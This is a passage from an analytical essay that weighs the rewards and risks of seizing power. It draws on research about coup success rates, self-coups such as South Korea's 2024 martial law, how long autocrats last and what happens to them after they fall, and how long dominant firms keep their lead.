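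Schumpeter thought market power had some value, since the hope of temporary monopoly profits was one reason firms innovated. A monopoly that lasts ten years can still make its owners rich, so the strength of his argument depends on how quickly leading firms lose their positions.

### A test at work

Few studies follow aggressive people from before they gain power. Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities … do not have an advantage in pursuing power at work*, did so in two studies of former students at American universities. The students had filled in personality questionnaires during their degrees, and in 2018, at least ten years later and about 14 on average, the researchers measured how much power the former students had at work. The researchers registered their analysis plans in advance.

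The first study covered 457 people, who reported their influence over decisions, their control over subordinates and their rank. The second covered another 214 and added ratings from 540 of their co-workers. Disagreeable people, who tended to be selfish, combative and manipulative, had gained no more power than others. The correlation between disagreeableness and later power (where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) was 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Extraversion did predict power in both studies, with a correlation of about 0.25. The researchers also found no advantage for moderately disagreeable people, or for disagreeable people in aggressive workplaces.

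Anderson and colleagues explain the result by two effects that cancel out. In the second study, people who intimidated others tended to have more power, as did people who were generous and helpful. Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous and helpful. This explanation is less secure than the main finding because the researchers measured behaviour and power at the same time, and having power may change how people behave.

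The study found that disagreeable people reached powerful positions about as often as agreeable ones. This is evidence against the idea that nastiness helps people rise, but it does not show that nastiness backfires. The study looked only at graduates of selective American universities, and it did not examine whether people kept power once they had it.

The study is even less informative about coups or firms. The researchers measured personality, and a calm and friendly officer can still lead a coup. Employees usually rise because bosses and colleagues let them, so losing goodwill hurts their chances, while a coup plotter may need the cooperation of only a few armed units. Companies do not have personalities in this sense, and they gain market power through prices, products and contracts. Medical Xpress (2020) reports that Anderson said the findings do not directly address electoral politics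 either, though he suggested that disagreeable politicians might have more difficulty keeping the alliances they need.

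## How often coups and self-coups succeed

Seizing power pays only if attempts succeed often enough to justify the risk. About half of coup attempts succeed, in the sense that the plotters hold power for at least a few days. Researchers disagree about how many attempts there have been, but they find nearly the same success rate.

| Dataset | Years | Attempts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
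| Colpus | 1946 to October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 50% |
| Powell and Thyne, as first published | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 50% |
| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 54% |

The Cline Center's figures here exclude conspiracies. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne warned users of their list to expect "substantial revisions", so their success rate could change.

The counts differ mainly because the datasets define coups differently. The Cline Center also includes self-coups, takeovers by rebels and resignations that soldiers force on a leader, while Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups and start five years later. The definitions differ over who acted and how openly, which has little to do with who won, so a looser definition adds both successes and failures. The Cline Center counts 279 more attempts than Colpus (173 more successes and 106 more failures), but its overall success rate is only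 about four percentage points higher.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The researchers draw on much of the same news coverage and have checked their cases against one another's lists, so they probably miss the same cases, such as plots that the police stopped before anyone acted.

The rate also varies little between Africa and the rest of the world. Chin's article in the Deccan Chronicle gives 111 successes in 225 African attempts, or 49%. Subtracting these from the Colpus totals leaves 188 successes in 376 attempts elsewhere, or 50%. Africa has had many coups because people there have attempted them more often, not because the attempts were more likely to work.

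The average success rate of one half is a poor guide to any particular plot, because some kinds of attempt nearly always succeed and others usually fail.

### Why soldiers join the side they expect to win

The political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain the difference in his book *Seizing Power*. He analysed coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and used hundreds of hours of interviews to reconstruct seven attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981. According to a review on the political science site Good Authority, Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing". He rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

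Singh's model is a standard game called the battle of the sexes. In the usual story, a couple prefer different events for the evening, but each would rather go to the other's choice than go alone. Army officers may similarly disagree about who should rule, but most would rather join the winning side than lose.

Suppose an officer gains 10 from being on the winning side and loses 30 from being on the losing side, with a bonus of 4 if the winners are also the people the officer prefers. Let *p* be the officer's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. An officer who prefers the government should still join the coup when

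10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) > −30*p* + 14(1 − *p*)

This simplifies to 84*p* > 44, so an officer who prefers the government joins the coup when *p* is above about 52%. An officer who prefers the plotters gets the bonus if the coup succeeds, and joins when *p* is above about 48%. Both will join if they think the coup has a 60% chance of succeeding, and both will oppose it if they think the chance is 40%. Their politics affect their choice only when *p* is between about 48% and 52%. With a bonus of 20 instead of 4, that range would be 40% to 60%, so expectations matter less in an army with strong political convictions.

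The expectation that a coup will succeed tends to be self-fulfilling, because officers join when they expect it to win, and it wins if enough of them join. Plotters therefore try to make success look certain. They announce that almost the whole military supports them and that any resistance is minor, often after seizing the main radio station. A broadcast is more useful than a series of phone calls because every officer who hears it knows that the others have heard it too.

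The theory also helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed. Officers told Singh that they did not want to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause or fire on other units, so once one side seems to be winning, the rest have good reason to give up.

Beth Rabinowitz, a political scientist who reviewed the book in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, finds the theory valuable but doubts that control of information matters as much as Singh claims. In Turkey in July 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster, the news channel CNN Türk and a major newspaper, and their coup still failed. That failure counts less against Singh's claim because President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had already spoken on CNN Türk by video call and urged his supporters to take to the streets, so the plotters were never the only ones addressing the public. Mobile phones have probably made that much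 harder to achieve.

Singh replies that the content of the message matters as well as control of the transmitter. He cites Hugo Chávez's failed 1992 coup in Venezuela, which had wide support but a garbled message. But people can find fault with almost any message after a coup has failed. In a fairer test, people would rate the plotters' broadcasts without knowing how the attempts ended.

Rabinowitz also questions one of the Ghanaian cases. Singh argues that an attempt in 1967 came close to succeeding because the plotters controlled the messages and so discouraged senior officers from resisting. But loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters anyway. Rabinowitz adds that plotters may find it easy to persuade soldiers that an unpopular government is finished, and very hard when the government is popular. In that case, popularity would still affect the result by changing what soldiers expect.

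The Soviet coup of August 1991 is better evidence for Singh's view. According to Rabinowitz, all the top officers supported it, and it still collapsed. If coups were simply battles, this one should have succeeded easily.

### Rank, violence and rival forces

Singh separates coups by senior commanders, middle-ranking officers and the lower ranks, and finds that low rank is strongly associated with failure. This makes sense if expectations decide the outcome. A chief of staff can call the other commanders to a meeting and send orders through the normal channels, so most soldiers first hear of the coup when it seems to be over. A captain has to capture a base or a television station before anyone will listen, and other officers may reasonably doubt that the captain can win.

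Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2023), in *Coup leaders*, identified who led 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them and civilians only a few. High-ranking officers were the largest group, which fits Tullock's view that people near the top are best placed to seize power. Middle-ranking and junior officers also led a substantial share, even though junior officers are less likely to succeed. Junior officers may overrate their chances, or have less to lose than generals do.

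Violence predicts the outcome of an attempt even more clearly. Chin reports that coups succeed 85% of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40% of the time when they cause more than 1,000 deaths. His explanation, which is close to Singh's, is that in a typical attempt much of the military stays neutral and waits to see who is winning. The chances are best for government insiders and senior officers who act in the capital, avoid bloodshed and have crowds on their side, and worst for junior officers and outsiders who start a bloody coup away from the capital and provoke mass protests.

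The level of violence depends partly on how much support the plotters have, which they cannot choose freely, so leaving their weapons behind would not necessarily raise their odds to 85%. When nobody threatens force, it is usually because the security forces are already united under a senior command, and a president facing a united army has little choice but to leave office. More people die when some units resist.

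Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command, which can make it harder for the security forces to unite against them. This practice is called counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) studied security forces in 110 countries and found that coup attempts were more likely to fail where rulers had such counterweights. Officers in a rival force have a separate commander and may lose a privileged position if the army takes over, so army plotters cannot assume that these officers will go along with a coup. But De Bruin did not find that counterweights reliably deterred attempts. Creating a new one made an attempt more likely soon afterwards, because it threatened the regular army.

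A presidential guard strong enough to stop the army is also strong enough to remove the ruler it protects, as events in Niger show. In 2023, General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded the presidential guard when he overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Bazoum. On 29 August 2026, rebel soldiers fought forces loyal to Tchiani's military government in the capital, Niamey. AP (2026) reported that the guard secured the palace and helped to retake the air base that the rebels had occupied.

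### Why sitting leaders usually win

Self-coups succeed much more often than ordinary coups. In Asia Times in December 2024, Chin and Joe Wright counted 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, of which more than four in five succeeded.

A sitting president already has most of what a coup plotter has to win. The army takes the president's orders, state media carry the president's speeches, and officials help the president just by doing their usual work. Plotters in an ordinary coup need at least some soldiers to disobey, while in a self-coup the president's opponents have to persuade soldiers and officials to do so.

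The success rate also depends on how self-coups are defined. Chin and Wright count only illegal moves, so they exclude Evo Morales of Bolivia, who got round term limits in 2017 with the courts' approval. They include Donald Trump's failed efforts to overturn the result of the 2020 US presidential election. Leaders who can get what they want through friendly judges don't need a self-coup, and including their cases would probably make the success rate for executive power grabs even higher.

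More than half of the 46 attempts were aimed at a court or legislature. Around 40% were meant to undermine elections or stop the winner from taking office. Only a quarter involved a declaration of emergency, and about one leader in five suspended or annulled the constitution. Self-coups have also become more common, with a third of the attempts falling in the decade before the article. Chin and Wright think this is partly because democracies have become less willing to punish the leaders who carry them out.

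Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, found a similar success rate using a different definition. He counted attempts by leaders, autocrats as well as elected ones, to extend their terms beyond the constitutional limit by extra-constitutional means. Of 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77%) succeeded. With so few cases, the gap between his figure and Chin and Wright's means little. Presidents in democracies and rulers of personalist regimes, where power centres on one individual, already have a lot of control over the state, and Zhu found that they were more likely than other leaders to make such attempts.

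An 80% success rate does not make a self-coup a good bet for every president. On the scale used earlier for coup plotters, a president who could retire comfortably would need a 75% chance of success, only slightly below the average rate, while one who expected to be prosecuted after leaving office might need only 25%. Leaders risk a position that is often much more valuable than that of a colonel attempting an ordinary coup.

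Leaders who fail at a self-coup usually lose office. In Chin and Wright's data, only one, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, stayed in power for more than a year afterwards. He remained president after a flawed election in 1994, but had to agree to a new one in 1996 in which he would not stand. Among the others, soldiers removed Dumarsais Estimé of Haiti in May 1950, and Peru's Congress impeached Pedro Castillo in December 2022. Chin and Wright say that most failures happen when military and party leaders desert the president, sometimes because large protests have made them nervous.

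### South Korea, December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea lost his own party's support within hours of declaring martial law late on 3 December 2024. He cited a threat from "pro-North Korean anti-state forces". The opposition controlled the National Assembly and had been blocking his agenda. According to ABC News' *South Korean prosecutor seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon* (2026), heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the building, but enough lawmakers got through to hold a vote. All 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law, and his Cabinet then lifted it.

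Chin and Wright thought it very unusual that Yoon had apparently acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. He does seem to have prepared a pretext. In a ruling of 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court found that he had approved drone flights into North Korea to provoke a response and so create the conditions for martial law.

Singh's theory fits the case well. The Assembly's vote showed soldiers, police and ministers all at once that the political leadership was against the president. It worked rather like a coup plotter's radio broadcast, except that it helped the president's opponents. South Korea's history probably mattered as well. Park Chung-hee in 1972 and Chun Doo-hwan in 1980 carried out successful self-coups there under military-dominated governments. By 2024 the country had been a democracy for more than 35 years, and Chin and Wright argue that long experience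 of democracy makes people more willing to defend it.

If Yoon had not attempted a self-coup, he could have governed until his term ended in May 2027, though against a hostile Assembly. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December 2024, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. It found that he had illegally used troops and police to seize the legislature, arrest opponents and establish unchecked rule for a "considerable time".

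Both sides appealed. Prosecutors asked for the death penalty in October 2026, although an execution is unlikely because South Korea has not carried one out since 1997. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to *Appellate ruling for Yoon Suk Yeol's insurrection to be made* (Yoon Min-sik, 2026). The former president says he acted within his constitutional powers to alert the public to a crisis and was not trying to hold power long term.

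Yoon will probably stay in prison for years whatever happens to that appeal. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year sentence in the first of the martial law cases to reach it (ABC News, *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In the drone case, the High Court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 because it took a narrower view of the crime of benefiting the enemy (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026). His one final acquittal was on a charge of lying in court about how he had planned a Cabinet meeting before he declared martial law (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

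### Africa since 2020

Ordinary coups have recently succeeded more often in Africa than their long-run average. The Conversation's *Coup contagion* (2025) counts 11 successful military takeovers and five failures on the continent between 2020 and mid-December 2025. Burkina Faso and Mali had two successful coups each. Chad, Gabon, Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Madagascar, Niger and Sudan had one each.

That is a success rate of 69%. Including the failed attempt in Niger in August 2026 lowers it to 11 out of 17, or 65%. A rate this high may be due to luck alone. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, 17 attempts would produce at least 11 successes about one time in six.

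The number of failures also depends on what counts as a coup. In May 2024, for example, an exiled politician led an armed attack on the presidential offices in Kinshasa, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and died in it. Most definitions would exclude this attack because the attackers came from outside the state. Counting two more disputed events as failures would lower the success rate to 58%. Successful coups are much easier to agree on because the change of government is obvious.

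Conditions may still have become easier for plotters. Chin argues that foreign pressure to restore civilian rule has weakened since the 1990s and 2000s, and that new military governments can now turn to Russia and China for support. If so, officers deciding whether to join a coup have less reason to fear that sanctions will bring down the new government. It is less clear that one coup inspires the next. Singh suspects that recent plotters have learned more from their own countries' long histories of military intervention than from their neighbours, and that coups cluster in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, because countries there have similar problems.

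Foreign help can also save a government. On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had seized control, which on Singh's account should have helped them a lot. But the presidential guard resisted, and the government regained the upper hand within hours. DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reports that Nigeria and a West African regional force supported the government, and that France helped with intelligence and logistics. In Niger nine months later, analysts and diplomats told AP that Russia's Africa Corps had given the junta air and ground support. The rebels in both countries needed to convince undecided soldiers that the government was finished, and outside forces made that hard.

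The attempt in Niger had several features that Chin associates with failure. The rebels were mostly young soldiers, some from the south-west, where Islamist insurgents have inflicted heavy losses on the army. They took officers hostage and fought for hours at the air base, and state television later showed dozens of captured men. They may not have been trying to take power. The defence minister described a breach of discipline and AP called it a mutiny, while Powell and Thyne tentatively recorded it as a coup attempt.

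In *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (allAfrica, 2026), Salah Ben Hammou, who studies coups, expects the underlying problem to continue. He argues that juntas in Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso took power by promising to defeat insurgents and have struggled to do so. Low-ranking soldiers bear most of the losses but have little say in how their commanders fight the war. In Niger in 2025, troops at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor conditions and shortages, then detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. If future coup attempts in the region come mainly from soldiers like these, attempts could become more frequent, but a smaller share would probably succeed.

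## How long autocrats last and how they end

About half of coup attempts succeed, but the usual definitions count a coup as successful once the plotters have held power for about a week. A winner's gain depends on how long they stay in office, how they leave it and how much the coup damages the country.

### Years in power

Most coup winners stay in office for a few years, and a small number stay for decades. Zhu found that leaders who took power in coups lasted about 6.6 years on average, while leaders who unconstitutionally extended their terms lasted an average of about 9.4 years after their legal terms should have ended. Both averages exclude leaders who fell within 180 days, so they somewhat overstate how long such leaders last.

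The longest reigns also pull up the averages. Zhu followed 154 coup-installed leaders, of whom 61 were still in office after five years, 32 after ten and 14 after twenty. One of the 14, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, took power in a bloodless coup in 1987 and ruled until a popular uprising in 2011. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik compiled data on dictators of all kinds between 1946 and 2008. Their median reign was about three and a half years.

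The type of regime makes a large difference. In a military regime, officers hold power as a group. In a dominant-party regime, such as China's, one party controls who gets office and stays in power when leaders change. The table uses Zhu's figures for all leaders, including those who took office normally. The adjusted risk accounts for factors such as economic conditions, political violence and how each leader came to power.

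| Regime | Years of rule observed | Leaders ousted | Ousted per 100 years of rule | Adjusted risk relative to dominant-party leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 656 | 60 | 9.1 | 3.2 times |
| Personalist | 1,551 | 82 | 5.3 | 1.8 times |
| Dominant-party | 2,610 | 63 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Presidential democracy | 1,819 | 39 | 2.1 | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Parliamentary democracy | 2,555 | 31 | 1.2 | 1.3 times (not significant) |

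In the same data, coup-installed leaders lost office by force or under pressure about 7.5 times per 100 years of rule, compared with 3.9 for leaders who had extended their terms and 2.4 for all others. But once Zhu adjusted for regime type and the other conditions, the remaining differences were small enough to be due to chance. He concludes that the kind of regime matters more than the route to power.

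Adjusting for regime type hides some of the harm that a coup does to its leader's prospects, because coups often put the army in charge and leaders of military regimes are the least secure. An officer who expects to head a junta would learn more from the unadjusted rates.

Selectorate theory predicts that rulers who need only a few backers will outlast democratic leaders. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) provides some support for this. It studied 2,130 leaders who held office between 1919 and 2003, and estimated the risk of a regular exit separately from the risk of removal by force. An autocrat who took office regularly and stayed at peace had almost no chance of a regular exit within five years, compared with about 88% for a prime minister in a parliamentary democracy. These estimates are very imprecise, but the gap is large.

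But that autocrat faced a higher risk of removal by force, about 14% over five years compared with 5% for the prime minister. The risk was about 21% for an autocrat who had also come to power by force.

### How a ruler becomes secure

When dictators are overthrown, regime insiders are usually responsible. In Svolik's data, roughly two thirds of dictators lost office by unconstitutional means, and insiders carried out more than two thirds of those removals. Insiders therefore overthrew nearly half of the dictators in the data.

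Svolik's earlier article, *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), explains how some rulers escape this danger. A dictator can use the position to take power from the ruling coalition, and the coalition can try to deter this by threatening a coup. Svolik calls the regime a contested dictatorship while that threat is credible, and an established dictatorship once the ruler has gathered so much power that the threat is no longer credible.

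The break-even odds show how a ruler can get from one to the other. Suppose that winning a coup is worth 10 to a general, failing is worth −10, and staying loyal is worth 2. The general then needs a 60% chance of success, so a coup with a 50% chance isn't worth trying. Now suppose the dictator starts replacing the general's allies, which lowers the value of staying loyal to −2. The general now needs only a 40% chance, so the same coup becomes worth trying. A dictator who expects this will hold back. But if the dictator can replace enough allies before the general notices, the chance of success may have fallen to 30%, which is too low for a coup, and the general has to accept the loss.

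Secrecy and patience therefore help dictators. Half of them are out of power within about three and a half years, so most of them probably never become established.

Erica Frantz, a political scientist who studies autocracies, says in an interview with Meduza, *a very grim portrait* (2023), that personalist rulers' early years can be unstable and that some fall to a coup before they have purged their rivals. Among those who reach 20 years in office, as Vladimir Putin has, she says death becomes the main way they leave. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022) also note that many autocrats have stayed in power through economic trouble and strong opposition. Rulers who last 20 years may have been unusually strong from the start, so these patterns don't prove that time in office makes a ruler safer.

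Some leaders in Zhu's data evidently concentrated power in their own hands and still lost it. Among those who fell, about 60 were running personalist regimes when they took office, and about 80 were by the time they fell.

### How failed coups help the ruler

A failed coup often leaves the ruler with more power than before. For *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, Koga collected data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries between 1969 and 2003. Koga argues that any coup, successful or not, temporarily makes it harder for the elite to organise another. After a failed coup, the most likely plotters are dead, in prison or abroad, and the remaining officers have good reason to distrust one another. The ruler can then purge people who were previously too dangerous to remove.

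A new ruler who has just won a coup has a similar opportunity to purge rivals. In *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, the same scholar, now writing as Jun Sudduth, argues that dictators purge their rivals when the risk of a coup is low. A purge threatens the people who could carry out a coup, so a dictator already at high risk of one may not dare to purge them.

The failed coup of July 2016 gave Turkey's President Erdoğan a reason to expand his power much faster. His government then dismissed more than 100,000 public employees, including many judges, teachers and officers. In April 2017 he narrowly won a referendum that replaced the parliamentary system with a powerful presidency. He had been gathering power for years before the coup and might have won these changes eventually without it.

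Failure is worse for plotters who mainly want to be rid of the ruler, because a failed coup gives the ruler more power. If an officer values winning at 10, staying put at 0 and the personal punishment for a failed coup at −10, the coup breaks even at a 50% chance of success. If counting the ruler's extra power lowers the value of failure to −15, the break-even chance rises to 60%.

### What happens to rulers who fall

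How a leader loses office strongly predicts what happens to them next. Goemans recorded the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving.

| How the leader left | Leaders | No punishment | Exile | Jail | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the country's rules | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregularly | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |

About 8% of the leaders who left office by regular means suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those who left by irregular means. Goemans explains that people who have just seized power want to stop the old ruler from organising a comeback. The old ruler can rarely expect help from the courts. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), who traced 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, found that about half of all regime changes replaced one autocracy with another.

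The 8% figure is probably too low for autocrats, because Goemans included leaders of every kind, and many of those who left by the rules were democratic politicians who had lost an election. A retiring dictator may have more enemies. Some of the 80% might also have faced punishment however they left, because they had committed serious crimes in office.

The danger of a violent end can affect how rulers govern. Goemans argues that leaders who fear a coup have more to gain from starting an international conflict, because they can send potential plotters to the front. Idi Amin, who had taken power in Uganda in a 1971 coup, was losing control of his army by 1978. He purged his inner circle, two regiments revolted, and the surviving rebels fled into Tanzania. Amin's troops pursued them and invaded. Tanzania fought back and drove him from power the next year.

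Goemans estimates that autocrats who came to power by force had about a 9% risk of irregular removal in their first year if they stayed at peace, and about a 24% risk if they started a war that year and lost it.

Regimes usually survive an autocrat's natural death in office. In *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 autocrats who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime remained intact through the following year in 87% of cases, compared with 43% after other kinds of exit. Frantz told Meduza that even personalist regimes survive the leader's death about 80% of the time, because the elite has strong reasons to keep things as they are.

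An orderly succession lets the ruler's family and friends keep their protection. Hafez al-Assad took power in Syria in a coup in 1970 and died in office in 2000, and his son Bashar succeeded him. But Frantz and Kendall-Taylor explain in Good Authority that most autocrats avoid naming a successor, who might build up support and try to remove them early.

### Exile is less safe than it was

Exile accounts for about half of the punishments that followed irregular exits, and it can be much better than prison. Amin lived in Saudi Arabia until he died in 2003. Some recent juntas have also been fairly lenient. Guinea's let Alpha Condé leave for medical treatment within months of overthrowing him in September 2021, and Gabon's let Ali Bongo and his family go to Angola in May 2025. Niger's junta, by contrast, was still holding Mohamed Bazoum two years after it seized power.

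Rulers linked to atrocities have faced a greater risk of prosecution abroad since October 1998, when British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, at the request of a Spanish judge. Pinochet went home in 2000 without standing trial, but others have been convicted. Charles Taylor of Liberia accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Nigeria gave him up three years later, and an international court sentenced him to 50 years in prison in 2012 for his part in war crimes in Sierra Leone. Hissène Habré, who had seized power in Chad in 1982, lived freely in Senegal for more than two decades before a special court there sentenced him to life imprisonment in 2016.

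Exile no longer looks safe for rulers who commit atrocities. This weakens the case for committing them to gain or keep power, but it may also make rulers who have already committed them harder to remove.

Bashar al-Assad has so far escaped punishment in Syria. He fled to Moscow in December 2024 as rebels approached Damascus. On 11 August 2026 a Syrian court convicted him in his absence of crimes including killings and torture, and sentenced him to death (Reuters, *Syria sentences absent Bashar al-Assad to death over killings, torture*, 2026). In October a Russian deputy foreign minister said the decision to grant him asylum was final (Lusa, *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad*, 2026).

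*Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile* (Perry, 2026) describes Assad as living under guard, with a penthouse in Moscow and a villa outside the city. He is comfortable, but his safety depends on a government that is courting Syria's new rulers and, in Perry's view, has little use for him. In a dataset like Goemans's he would count only as an exile, because the death sentence came 20 months after he lost power.

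### What is left to rule

A coup also damages the economy the winner takes over. In *Political Fragility*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Aya and Tucker (2026) studied 308 coup attempts between 1970 and 2023, of which 148 succeeded. They estimate that a coup reduces economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year, and total growth over the following five years by about five points.

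Countries that have coups tend to be poorer and less stable already, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the damage. Aya and Tucker therefore gave more weight to coup-free years in countries that resembled the coup countries in life expectancy, trade, population growth, dependence on natural resources and number of recent coups. They also adjusted for the previous year's growth.

Some of the estimated effect may still reflect weak economies leading to coups. In the countries that had coups, growth averaged 4.0% in ordinary years, 2.7% in the year before a coup, and just over 1% in the year of the coup. Annual figures also can't separate the months before a coup from those after it.

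Sanctions seem to account for much of the worst damage. In the year of a coup, growth was 1.4 points lower without financial sanctions and 4.3 points lower with them. Sanctions may not have caused the whole difference, because other countries may be quicker to punish the most harmful coups. Successful coups appeared to do more damage than failed ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

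The winner bears little of the economic loss directly. Suppose a ruler can take 2% of a $20 billion economy, or $400 million a year. If the economy ends up 5% smaller, the ruler loses $20 million a year but still takes $380 million, having previously got nothing. The country as a whole loses $1 billion a year, mostly through lower consumption and investment. But the loss may also hurt the winner indirectly, since Goemans and Zhu both find that leaders are more likely to lose office by force when growth is weak.

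### The odds of winning and leaving safely

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a coup attempt ends with its leader taking power and later leaving it unpunished. About half of attempts succeed. About half of the winners later lose power irregularly: Zhu counts 75 of 152 coup-installed leaders, or 49%, and in Archigos the share for everyone who entered irregularly between 1945 and 2015 is a little over half. Applying Goemans's punishment rates to each half gives

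0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 8% = 44%

About 44% of those who win power suffer exile, jail or death. Since only half of attempts succeed, out of every 100 attempts, about 28 end in power and a safe exit, 22 end in power followed by punishment, and 50 fail.

The calculation combines averages from different samples. Goemans's rates cover leaders of all kinds from 1919 to 2003, while the coup figures start after the Second World War. Zhu's count leaves out winners who fell within 180 days and treats leaders still in office as if they had escaped. The calculation also assumes that punishment depends only on how a ruler leaves office, though former coup leaders may face harsher treatment than other rulers who fall in the same way.

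| Assumption | Winners who escape punishment | Attempts ending in power and a safe exit |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 56% | 28% |
| 65% of winners lose power irregularly, not 50% | 45% | 23% |
| 20% of those who leave regularly face punishment, not 8% | 50% | 25% |
| Exile does not count as punishment | 79% | 39% |

These figures cover only the first year after a ruler leaves office. They are also averages over very different plots, and senior officers probably do better than average and junior officers worse.

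The same method gives better odds for leaders who try to extend their own terms. In Zhu's data, 64 of 83 such attempts succeeded, and 20 of the 58 leaders whose later tenure he analysed were eventually ousted. At those rates, about 52% of attempts would end in longer rule and a safe exit. This is probably too high, because some of these leaders, including Putin, are still in office and may yet be ousted. On Goemans's figures, a president who leaves on time has about a 92% chance of avoiding punishment, so a leader who tries to stay gives up a good deal of safety for the chance of several more years in power.

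Whether 28% is good enough for a coup plotter depends on what he expects if he stays put. Suppose again that ruling and retiring safely is worth 10, ruling and then being punished is worth −4, and failing is worth −10. Given the 56% chance of safe retirement and 44% chance of punishment above, winning is worth 0.56 × 10 − 0.44 × 4, or about 3.8. If staying put is worth 0 to an officer, he needs a 72% chance of success to justify a coup, far higher than the average coup's chance. If he expects a purge and staying put is worth −5, he needs only 36%.

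## Whether dominant firms stay dominant

Leading firms tend to keep their position much longer than dictators do, but most lose it eventually. The growth of big business over the past century can hide this turnover. If ten firms make 60% of a country's sales today and ten different firms make 80% in thirty years, concentration will have risen even though all the original leaders have lost their places. A firm deciding whether to fight for control of a market needs to know how long individual leaders last.

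### A century of rising concentration

*100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses tax statistics that group corporations by size to estimate concentration in the United States from 1918 to 2018. The share of corporate assets held by the largest 1% of corporations rose from 70% in 1931 to 97% in 2018. Their share of sales rose from 60% in 1959 to 80% in 2018. Concentration rose more before the 1970s in manufacturing and mining, and more afterwards in services, retail and wholesale.

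Their preferred explanation is economies of scale, which means that the average cost of a product falls as a firm makes more of it. Software that costs $10 million to write costs $10 per customer with a million customers and $1 with ten million. Writing in ProMarket, the three economists report that the timing and size of the rise in concentration in each industry closely matched the industry's investment in research and information technology. This is suggestive, but large firms may also spend more on research because they are large. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of their work, *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (2023), acknowledges that the precise cause is hard to determine.

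The trend extends beyond the United States. Ma, Zhang and Zimmermann found in *Business Concentration around the World* that in six advanced economies, the top 1% of firms typically made about 50% of sales in the 1950s and about 80% by the 2010s. A change in one country's competition policy could not explain a rise across several countries.

None of this shows that individual firms have more market power. The United States had about 5.8 million corporations in 2010, so the top 1% contained about 58,000, many of which faced strong competition. A small firm can also have a monopoly. Ma and colleagues give the example of a small rental company that controls most of the housing market in one Chicago neighbourhood and probably has more market power than most Walmart stores. Profits as a share of sales also show no long-run trend in the American data. *Some Facts about Dominant Firms*, by Gutiérrez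 and Philippon, looked only at the very largest companies and found that they had not grown relative to the US economy since 1960.

Concentration can stay about the same while the leading companies change. Time's *The Economy Bigness Competition* cites figures from a researcher named Kaplan showing that the 100 largest American companies' share of corporate assets in their fields rose only from 24.6% in 1909 to 26.7% in 1948. Over the same period, iron and steel companies' share of the group's assets fell from 31% to 12%, while oil companies' share rose from 8% to 29%.

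### How leaders lose their place

The longest record of market leadership covers brands. *Long-Term Market Leadership Persistence* (Golder, Irwin and Mitra, 2013) uses archives to identify the leading brand in 125 product categories in seven separate years between 1921 and 2010. The time it took for half of the leaders to lose their position ranged from 12 to 52 years, depending on the era and the type of product. If the risk is the same every year, a leader's annual chance of losing its position is about 5.6% for the 12-year figure and 1.3% for the 52-year figure. By comparison, half of the dictators in Svolik's data were out of power within about three and a half years.

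Leading brands of food and household supplies kept their lead longer than average, while those of clothing and durable goods lost it sooner. Leads were also shorter in recent decades. Brands that lost the lead very rarely got it back, so Golder and colleagues advise managers to fight hard to keep it.

These results apply only loosely to dominant firms. A brand can lead a fragmented market with a small share and no power over prices. A company may also keep its lead while replacing its own best-selling brand with a newer one.

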